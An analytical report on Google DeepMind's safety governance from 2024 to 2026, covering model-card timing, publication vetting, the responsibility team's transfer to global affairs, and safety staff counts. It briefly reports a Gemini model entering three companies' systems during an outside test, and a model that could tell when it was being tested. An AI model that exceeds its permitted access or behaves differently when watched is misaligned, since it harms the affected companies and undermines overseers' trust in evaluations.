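| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Same month | Relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's, plus new cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | 0 | Yes, with a separate report |

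The longest gap was in the first year after the Responsible AI teams moved. In April 2025, an expert named Woodside observed in All Global News' *Google AI Model Report* that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had released a new generation, Gemini 2.0, in between. Google's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a note that it was released "as an experimental model only", the same reason Doshi gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

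Google's record was much better from November 2025. It published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day of release, although it called the release a "public preview", a label that might have delayed the card a year earlier. In practice this met much of the parliamentarians' first demand. Google had also named its outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro, which partly met the third. It is hard to know whether the parliamentarians' letter caused any of this, since the embarrassment of April 2025 may have been enough by itself.

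### What the newer cards contain

Google can reasonably rely on earlier test results when a model is clearly weaker than one it has already tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says the model is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any Critical Capability Level in the Frontier Safety Framework. Gemini 3 Flash was therefore unlikely to reach one.

By mid-2026 this reasoning was less convincing. Google used Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for Gemini 3.5 Flash because 3.1 Pro was still its most generally capable model. In the benchmarks from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), 3.1 Pro leads on academic questions and abstract puzzles, but 3.5 Flash does better on several tests of coding and office work.

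The gap was wider for the next model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.9% on a test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro, and 49% on a test of long software projects, against 12%. Google nevertheless wrote that the new model showed no "material increases in performance" in the areas the Framework covers, which include automating AI research. The only new dangerous-capability tests it reported for 3.6 Flash were in cybersecurity. Google could fairly reply that doing well on a benchmark is far from replacing a research team, but the machine learning scores were a good reason to test for automated AI research again too.

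Gemini 3.7 Flash followed 23 days after the card for 3.6 Flash, and this time Google ran a full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons but no tracked or critical level. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate, usable information from the model for every step of both scenarios. Google still placed it below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the model gave some details only when an expert steered it towards them. In the stealth tests, the model could tell when it was being tested but could not get around the restrictions.

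The weapons results are confusing. Google ruled out the lower, tracked level because the model lacked the depth to complete the most important routes to harm, but according to the next row of the table, some experts had completed both scenarios. The two levels may involve different scenarios or kinds of attacker, but Google did not explain this in the card. Readers can at least see the problem and ask about it, which they could not do with Gemini 2.5 Pro's first card.

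Google discloses less about product responsibility work. It reports most of its automated content-safety scores as changes from an earlier model, without the underlying rate. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse than 3.6 Flash on a test of its written answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether that means a rise from 1% to about 2% or from 20% to about 21%. They also cannot add up the changes from one model card to the next, because Google keeps revising the tests and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google says its staff checked the failures by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious.

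A card also covers only what Google knows and chooses to report at release. In May 2026 a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test by an outside firm. Google confirmed this in September, after press reports.

### Tighter vetting of research papers

Outsiders also learn about Google DeepMind's models from its research papers. On 1 April 2025, while Google was still promising a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the *Financial Times* reported that the unit had made it harder for researchers to publish. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers faced a six-month embargo. Fortune (2026) says the embargo covered strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

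The account came from seven current and former research scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Three former researchers said Google DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the unit held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

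Keeping a new training method from competitors is normal commercial behaviour and has little to do with safety. Holding back unflattering comparisons is worse, because people choosing a chatbot for medical questions, for example, would want to know which one makes more mistakes. It also resembles the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020. But former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, and the scientists described a reluctance to publish rather than a written ban.

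Despite the vetting, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team published disappointing results on debate and sparse autoencoders. But failures of research methods embarrass a company much less than evidence that its main product is unsafe. The reported embargo could plausibly delay a paper on a weakness in Gemini, because such a paper would be both sensitive and about generative AI.

Some people who study recruitment think the policy also led staff to leave Google. Researchers at the data firm Zeki told Fortune that tighter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded people. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The timing fits that explanation, but people also leave for money or to join a lab they think is ahead.

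### Who answers for disclosure

Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety governance depend heavily on the documents it publishes. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April 2026 version better overall than the earlier ones. But it called the governance section "thin" and found that the Framework still relied on Google's own judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside. Google had issued press releases for the earlier versions but not for this one. The review is one person's reading of the rules, so it cannot show how well staff follow them.

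None of the model cards, statements or press accounts names a team or executive responsible for publishing safety results on time. Unnamed spokespeople and the head of product answered questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK addressed its letter to Hassabis, who led all of Google DeepMind. Helen King's responsibility team plausibly had the job, because she co-chaired the council that reviewed safety assessments, but no source states this.

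In the Gemini 3.6 Flash model card, Google writes that the specialists who try by hand to make its models misbehave work in Trust and Safety, outside the model development team, and report their main findings to that team. In the cards for 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, it says only that they work outside the development team. The cards do not identify who decides when to publish the results.

The delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came eleven months after Pichai made his promise. Google's public explanations concerned the model's label and future reports, and no one at the company publicly took responsibility for the missing card. This does not prove that Pichai broke his promise, because every manager at Google may know who signs off a model card.

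### Structure or competition

One explanation for the late card is that no executive outside Hassabis's reporting line had an obvious duty to insist on it. By October 2024, Hassabis oversaw most of the work on Gemini and its safety.

Competition explains the delay just as well. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, the same gap as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model", much as Google had called its own model experimental. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. At the end of August, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that standards were falling across the industry as companies felt more pressure to be first. The Trump administration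 was also promising lighter regulation, which made it less risky to break a voluntary pledge.

These companies organised their safety teams differently but had similar failures, which suggests competition is the more likely explanation. But these are only the cases that journalists and campaigners noticed, and there is no count of the releases that went well. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had singled out Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby, in London.

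The reporting lines for Gemini and its safety staff stayed broadly the same from October 2024 until the changes of August 2026, yet the delay in publishing model cards fell from 22 days to none. The structure therefore cannot explain the improvement by itself. Weaker competition cannot explain it either, because the pressure on Google grew. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Google had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines in recent months. Google still published cards promptly for the models it released that spring and summer. Public criticism, practice or a stricter Framework could each account for the change.

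Google has never reorganised its teams while competition stayed the same, or the reverse, so the two causes can't be separated. Competition helped produce both the 2023 merger and the 2024 reorganisation, so a late model card since then could be the result of either competition or the new structure. There are also very few releases from before April 2024 to compare with later ones.

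## August and September 2026: the responsibility team leaves Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Three weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the AI responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, would move in early September from the unit to global affairs. Trust and Safety was already there, and so were the few members of the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) who had stayed in the compliance office.

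### Kavukcuoglu takes over

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would also keep running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, would lead the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the unit.

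Jeff Dean left the same day after 27 years at Google. He had once managed both the Brain team and the researchers who studied its models' social effects. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*, he took three colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, to a new company called Discovery Loop. Alphabet's shares closed about 4% lower.

The change replaced Hassabis with Kavukcuoglu at the top of the safety staff's reporting line. Kavukcuoglu now oversaw Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Pichai did not include safety or responsibility in that list, though Anca Dragan's organisation and King's team presumably came under Kavukcuoglu with the rest of the unit. Hassabis would advise him. A researcher who lost an argument about a launch could still write to Hassabis, but Hassabis no longer ran the unit from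 day to day.

The break may have been less sudden than it looked. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three anonymous DeepMind engineers, one of whom said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been looking after the Gemini models "for a while".

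Kavukcuoglu was the first-named author of the 2022 paper on DeepMind's ethics review of AlphaFold before its release. But Google was under much more pressure over Gemini in August 2026 than DeepMind had been over AlphaFold. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and the engineers blamed Google for not prioritizing coding sooner. One described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had spent recent months urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, according to two people familiar with his remarks, cited in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026).

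When Google announced the merger in 2023, Pichai and Hassabis both promised that the new unit would work safely and responsibly. Neither man used the word "safety" in his note of August 2026. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", and Hassabis came closest to the subject when he wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right so that AI goes well for humanity. The omission is weak evidence about their priorities, since both notes are short and mostly about people's jobs. But neither man explained what would happen to the safety teams.

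### DeepMind's independence

Some staff thought Google was absorbing the lab. The engineers told Nolan that Google DeepMind had lost some of its independence because it had no chief executive, and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Kavukcuoglu had moved there from London over the previous year, Hindustan Times reported. One engineer called the August change a small step in a gradual trend.

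Google disputed this. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the unit would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu. Research autonomy is narrower than the independence DeepMind's founders once sought, and would not necessarily cover a team that reviews and tests models. By the end of August, Google was planning to move such a team out of Google DeepMind. The transfer, which DIGITIMES described as part of a wider reorganisation in early September, fits the engineers' account better than the spokesperson's.

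### Resignations and the Pentagon contract

At least one safety researcher had already resigned for a different reason. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, left in June and said a Pentagon contract had prompted his decision. Google had signed the contract in April, allowing the Department of Defense to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider.

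Turner wrote publicly that he had spent months arguing against the deal inside the company, without success. He had also tried to win Dean over. Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Other AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, signed similar agreements, while Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

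The employees could also no longer appeal to Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, because Google had removed it from its AI Principles in February 2025. Google DeepMind used the Principles to evaluate its projects, so a reviewer who thought a military contract was wrong would have had to argue from the more general parts that remained, such as the aim of benefiting society.

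The union drive at Google DeepMind also began with the removal. London staff launched a bid for recognition in May 2026, after the Pentagon deal. It was the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. Staff who want a union presumably think the existing ways of objecting are inadequate, and they had reached that view before anyone reported a plan to move the responsibility team.

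### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The account of the transfer comes from one reporter, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) credits her and reports that the newspaper had seen the internal email announcing the change. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the fullest summary, adds that the newspaper had also seen discussions on an internal message board. Other outlets mostly repeated Woo's findings, so their articles add little independent confirmation. Still, an internal email is good evidence of a plan, and Google defended the move instead of denying it.

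Besides testing Google's models for weapons risks, the team studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

The team was due to move in the week of 31 August, though the dates in the coverage are slightly vague. Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that the team would move "next week", in an article published the same week as OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face attack. DIGITIMES gave the date as "early September", which agrees with this. These articles all appeared before the team was due to move, so they describe a plan.

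Members of the team told managers that the change would weaken their independence. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES adds that people inside the company worried about the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. The AGI safety team has said that unnamed partner teams ran the tests of cyberattack skills, and King's team may have been one of them.

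Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". After splitting the RESIN team in 2024, Google had also promised that the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

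Google may have refused the transfers to stop people from escaping a decision they disliked. It may also have had the ordinary aim of keeping a specialised team staffed, because if the weapons testers all left for research jobs, nobody would be left to run the tests. It would help to know how many people asked, and whether they included the specialists who would be hardest to replace. The requests do show that some of the people who knew the work best expected to do it better inside Google DeepMind.

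### Who stayed

Some headlines gave the impression that Google DeepMind was losing all of its safety staff. DIGITIMES, for example, called the group Google's "AI safety team" in its headline and a responsibility team in the article. Most readers would take "AI safety team" to include the researchers who study loss of control.

Only King's team was due to leave. No account mentions Dragan's organisation moving, so its AGI safety team, Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment appear to have stayed.

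The weapons tests were due to go to global affairs, although they concern one of the most severe risks in the Frontier Safety Framework. Gemini Safety works on a current product but stayed. So Google did not divide its staff between frontier safety research and product responsibility work. The division is closer to one between people who change models and people who examine them, but the AGI safety team does both.

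The reports on the transfer do not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council, which King co-chaired, so it is unclear whether she kept that role. If she kept it, the council would have a co-chair whose managers did not build Gemini, which might make it more willing to object. If she gave it up, the unit would lose the executive who connected the council to the weapons testers.

### The same division as RESIN

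Google had already put an ethics team, RESIN, in global affairs by January 2023, and it gave a similar reason for that move.

| | RESIN, by January 2023 | AI responsibility team, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30, in early 2024 | About 90 |
| Main work | Reviewing projects against the AI Principles | Testing for weapons risks and studying chatbots' effects on users |
| Contact with developers | Mostly when a team asked for a review | Shared a unit with Gemini's developers until the move |
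| Staff's worry | Work would shift towards protecting Google | Less independence and less sight of Gemini |
| Google's reason | More centralised governance | Responsibility teams closer together |

RESIN could work from another division, although not always well, because its reviewers could do much of their job with a description of a product, a list of its likely users and somebody else's test results. King's team would find it harder, because its weapons testers need the model itself, along with the tools and computing power that an attacker might use.

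RESIN's history suggests the new arrangement could go wrong in two ways. Developers could refuse to let people from another division test unfinished products, as an anonymous former employee said they could in RESIN's time. Or senior leaders could approve a launch that the testers had warned against, as they did with Bard. King's team would be harder to ignore than RESIN because it would be larger and more technical, and its weapons results feed into a written framework. Its studies of chatbot users would be easier to ignore than its weapons results, because ordinary psychological effects fall outside that framework.

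### The case for bringing the teams together

Google has not publicly explained how the move would strengthen safety. One reasonable argument is that the move would put King's team in the same division as Trust and Safety, which tests Google's products.

This could help most with problems that begin in the model and appear in a product. Suppose King's researchers find that long conversations late at night leave some users more anxious. Trust and Safety may already have complaints of the same pattern from Gemini app users, and it can press for a limit or a warning in every product that uses the model. Under one head, the two groups could share findings early and stop building similar tests twice.

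Another argument for the September move, which Google did not make, is that it would give the testers a different boss. In Google DeepMind, they answered to the executive who had to deliver Gemini, who from 5 August was Kavukcuoglu. The flagship model was late and a co-founder was pushing everyone to concentrate on it, so a tester with bad news could reasonably want to report to someone else.

But neither argument requires the testers to join the lobbying division. Google could have given them their own reporting line to Pichai, or to a committee of Alphabet's board, and still organised regular meetings with Trust and Safety. The work on internal audit in AI companies recommends a line to the board for this reason. Moving the testers to global affairs separates them from the developers but puts them under an executive with other interests to protect.

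### Access and independence

Staff raised access and independence together, but they are different problems and need different solutions.

Pichai had moved the Responsible AI teams in 2024 to bring them closer to the models, but the 2026 plan would move a responsibility team further away. Google may have changed its mind about keeping such teams close to the models, or it may think that weapons testing needs this less than fairness research does. It has not said publicly which is the case, or whether any of the people who moved in 2024 were among the 90.

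Weapons testing does seem to benefit when testers work closely with developers. If testers learn that the developers have just added a large amount of chemistry data, or taught the model to run laboratory software, they can design a test for it. If they learn this only when the finished model arrives, they may run their old tests and miss the new ability. This seems to be what the staff meant about asking the right research questions. Testers don't have to share an office with developers, since outside organisations test Google's models too. But Google decides when those organisations get a model, and the UK AI Security Institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. An internal team in another division should get earlier access than that, but to be sure of it, the team would need a written right to see unfinished models and the developers' plans.

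In global affairs, the team would be more independent of Gemini's developers but less independent of the people who speak for Google to governments. Which matters more probably depends on what the team finds. If testers discovered that Gemini could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, a policy executive would want it fixed quickly, because a disaster would ruin Google's standing with governments. The executive might be less keen to publish the details, but there are good security reasons to withhold them anyway.

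Research on users is more exposed. If the team found that some teenagers become dependent on the Gemini app while Google's lobbyists were telling a legislature that it did not need a new chatbot law, the head of the division would have a reason to ask for another study or softer wording. The researchers would know this when they chose their next project. This example is hypothetical, and nothing public shows that global affairs has treated research this way. Google DeepMind's publication rules were also strict before the move, so the researchers did not have complete freedom there either.

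The worry about access seems stronger than the worry about independence. The team would certainly be further from the developers, and Google's public statement offers nothing to replace the access it would lose. Whether the team became less independent depends on arrangements that outsiders cannot see, such as who would write King's performance review and whether a failed weapons test could delay a launch without her new managers' agreement. Google's statement doesn't settle this, because a team that can "inform" safety can give advice that others are free to reject.

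### Where the effects would show

Gemini 4 is the first flagship generation to come out after the planned transfer, but it is an imperfect test of the transfer's effects. Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 by early August, when King's team was still in Google DeepMind, so some of the early work on its risks probably took place under the old arrangement. Outsiders would learn more from a later model that people in global affairs had tested from the start.

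It may be hard to tell from the documents who ran the tests. In its recent model cards, Google usually says only that its specialist testers work outside the development team, which would be true of King's team both before and after the move. Changes in the results would be easier to see. The weapons results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, published on 13 August, are a good baseline. If Google later replaced such tests with arguments from an earlier model's results, or the tests came weeks after a launch, poorer access could be the cause, but so could competition or a shortage of staff.

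The team's studies of chatbot users could dwindle with less notice. The Frontier Safety Framework does not require them, and Google would not have to explain a decline.

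## How many people did the work

Helen King's responsibility team had about 90 members when Google decided to move it. Google does not appear to have published a headcount for any of its safety or responsibility teams between 2023 and 2026, so the available numbers come from employees, journalists with sources inside the company, and outside data firms that estimate staff numbers. These numbers measure different things at different dates.

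### Responsible AI and Responsible Innovation

The only public figures for the Responsible AI teams are old and vague. In 2021 a Google spokesman said the company had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. That same year Marian Croak promised to double the AI ethics staff to 200, which implies that it had about 100 people. Both figures could be right, because the spokesman may have included engineers, reviewers and policy staff whom Croak left out. Google defined neither figure. A year later Croak told Tech Brew only that the teams were still growing. No public headcount exists from April 2024, when Pichai moved these teams to Google DeepMind.

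The Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) had about 30 people, according to Best of AI's *Google splits up its responsible AI team*, a digest of the WIRED report on the split.

### The AGI safety team

The only estimate of the AGI safety team's size comes from a comment thread. In their August 2024 overview, Shah and colleagues wrote that the team had grown by 39% in the previous year and by 37% so far that year. When a reader asked how big it was, one author replied that anything from 30 to 50 people was "defensible", depending on where one drew the boundary. That range covers AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, but excludes people working on the safety of current models or on their resistance to attack.

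The two growth rates multiply to 1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90, so the team nearly doubled in about 20 months. Its size of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 implies roughly 22 to 36 at the end of 2023 and 16 to 26 at the end of 2022. The author conceded that the boundary used for the growth rates was arbitrary, but expected other boundaries to give similar rates. The overview does not separate new employees from colleagues who transferred within the company, so some of the growth may have come from transfers.

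No source gives the team's size after August 2024. In February 2025, Shah (2025) advertised jobs in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* and said the team would probably not hold another public hiring round that year. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised several more jobs, across every area of the team's research. The advertisements show that the team wanted to grow, but any new hires may only have replaced people who left, as Alex Turner did in June 2026. My best guess is that the team is somewhat larger than in 2024, but no source confirms this.

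### Google DeepMind as a whole

The Information, a technology news site, put Google DeepMind at about 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The figures come from Erin Woo's chart of the unit's leaders, updated in September 2025. But they also appear in a March 2025 edition, so the count is at least that old and the 2,500 probably dates from around the merger.

Some of this growth came from other Google teams joining the unit, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot, according to The Information. An analysis by the data firm Zeki gives a rough idea of how much hiring there was. It found that the unit's research and engineering staff had grown by 27% a year, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, 2,500 people would have become about 4,000 in two years. The Information's figures imply growth of about 50% a year. Transfers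 could explain much of the gap, but so could hiring in roles that Zeki does not count, such as managers and non-technical staff.

Other estimates of the total differ by thousands. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) gives 4,013 in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023, for DeepMind Technologies, the British company. That may leave out some Google DeepMind staff legally employed by Google. TrueUp, a jobs tracker, gives 7,000 without saying whom it includes. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that a union would negotiate for 1,200 employees in the London office, which is only one of several.

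| Group | Figure | Date | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESIN | About 30 | January 2024 | The team before Google split it | Press report, summarised by Best of AI |
| Responsible AI teams | "Hundreds" | 2021 | Undefined; no figure exists for 2023 to 2026 | Company spokesman, in BloombergQuint |
| AGI safety team | 30 to 50 | 2024 | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety | Staff, in a reply under the overview by Shah and colleagues |
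| AGI safety team | Up 39%, then 37% | 2023, then 2024 to August | One chosen boundary of the team | Staff, Shah and colleagues |
| AI responsibility team | About 90 | August 2026 | King's team | *Wall Street Journal* report, repeated by DIGITIMES and Blueprint for Free Speech |
| Google DeepMind | 2,500, then 5,600 | About 2023, then March 2025 at the latest | All employees, including teams that transferred in | Press, The Information |
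| Google DeepMind | 1,917, then 4,013 | 2023, then March 2026 | Employees of DeepMind Technologies | Outside estimate, Revelio Labs |
| Google DeepMind | 7,000 | 2026 | Undefined | Outside estimate, TrueUp |
| Google DeepMind, research and engineering | Up 27% a year | Since 2022 | Scientists and engineers, without managers or non-technical staff | Outside estimate by Zeki, in Nolan |
| Google DeepMind, London | 1,200 | December 2026 | Employees a union would represent | Press, Steinhorn |

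The company's own figure is the oldest and vaguest in the table.

### The share of staff working on safety

A narrow count of Google DeepMind's safety staff includes only the AGI safety team. A broad count adds King's responsibility team. Taking 40 people for the AGI safety team, the middle of the range, and 5,600 for the whole unit gives these shares:

| Count | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
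|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 5,600 | 0.7% |
| Broad, before the 2026 transfer | 40 + 90 = 130 | 5,600 | 2.3% |
| Broad, after the 2026 transfer | 40 | 5,600 − 90 = 5,510 | 0.7% |

The transfer cuts the broad share by more than two thirds, but the share measured across all of Google does not change. No account of the transfer mentions job losses, and iXBT, a Russian technology site citing Quartz, reported that the team would keep its headcount and its access to computing power.

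The percentages are rough because the three inputs come from three different years. The broad share falls by about two-thirds with either total, from 3.2% to 1.0% with Revelio Labs' and from 1.9% to 0.6% with TrueUp's, so the choice of total hardly affects the size of the drop. The size of the AGI safety team matters much more. If that team had doubled to 80 people by 2026, the broad share would have fallen by about half, from 3.0% before the transfer to 1.5% after it.

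Even the broad count leaves out most of Anca Dragan's organisation. The sizes of Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment are not public. So "0.7% of Google DeepMind works on safety" would be wrong for the unit after the transfer, because the figure covers only one team within it.

### What a headcount misses

Computing power is the most obvious omission, because a safety researcher at an AI company may need a lot of it. Google has published no computing budget for any of these teams. The omission mattered less for the AGI safety team, at least in early 2025, when Shah wrote that none of its projects were short of computing power. He guessed that increasing the number of people by a given percentage, up to 25%, would have about ten times the impact of increasing computing power by the same percentage. He was recruiting, which gave him a reason to say both that people were needed and that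 computing power was plentiful. King's weapons testers, whose tests also need computing power, may well be in a different position.

Spending would measure people and computing together. Shah was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on its AGI safety team. Google's researchers are expensive, so a small team can cost as much as a large programme of grants. His comparison excluded Google's other relevant work, such as making models harder to attack.

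A table of team sizes leaves out part-time helpers. If all 423 Principles Pioneers, the volunteers who helped RESIN, had used their full allowance of a fifth of their working time, they would have done the work of about 85 full-time employees, nearly three times the size of RESIN. They probably did much less than that.

The same problem affects frontier safety, because the work is now spread across the many Google teams that Shah and Farquhar mention. An engineer who spends two days a week building a monitor into Gemini is doing safety work but is counted as a model builder. The number of people helping could therefore have risen a lot while the safety team stayed the same size.

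People outside the company also do some of the work. Shah wrote that about ten members of his team did substantial mentoring, and that over a year they had supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. He also wrote that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. He called this comparison "a very dumb baseline" because it ignores the quality of the papers and any unpublished work. Still, the comparison is a reason to be careful about ranking companies by the size of their safety teams.

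The amount of work one person can do has also changed since 2023. Farquhar and Shah care mostly about how productive engineering applicants are with AI coding agents. They allow the agents in every engineering interview and expect most applicants who refuse to use them to fail. If the agents help as much as that suggests, 40 people in 2026 can run more experiments than 40 people could in 2024, though the people building Gemini presumably have the same agents.

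Headcount is least useful for judging who can delay a release. Google launched Bard even though RESIN's reviewers warned that it was not ready, and it isn't clear that ten more reviewers would have changed that. At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves models, and a few people with a vote there could have more influence than 90 who can only advise. In his interview with Wiblin, Shah argued that carrying out safety work within the competing constraints of an AI company is a bigger problem than knowing what work to do. More staff can help with that if they have the standing to get a change into the model.

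### Which changes were real

Public evidence cannot establish how many of the 90 people who left in 2026 had arrived in April 2024. Reports on the 2026 transfer describe the team's work but do not list its members, and the number of Responsible AI researchers who moved in 2024 was never public. There may be some overlap, because King's team studied how chatbots affect their users, which is close to what several of Croak's researchers did. But DeepMind had its own ethics staff before the merger, and Croak's group described nothing like the team's weapons testing in what it published about itself.

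Three of the changes covered here are transfers:

- About 27 people from RESIN joined Trust and Safety in early 2024.
- An unknown number of Responsible AI researchers joined Google DeepMind in April 2024.
- About 90 people were due to leave Google DeepMind for global affairs in September 2026.

None of them tells us whether Google as a whole had more or fewer people working on safety and responsibility.

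The AGI safety team's growth is the best-documented increase, but the evidence is the team's own percentages, which run only to August 2024. Google DeepMind as a whole also hired. Zeki estimates that about twelve researchers or engineers joined for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Its figures do not separate out safety staff, so they cannot show whether safety hiring also slowed.

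The only reported job cuts in any of these groups were in Trust and Safety in early 2024, just after most of RESIN had moved there. The number of former reviewers affected, if any, is not public.
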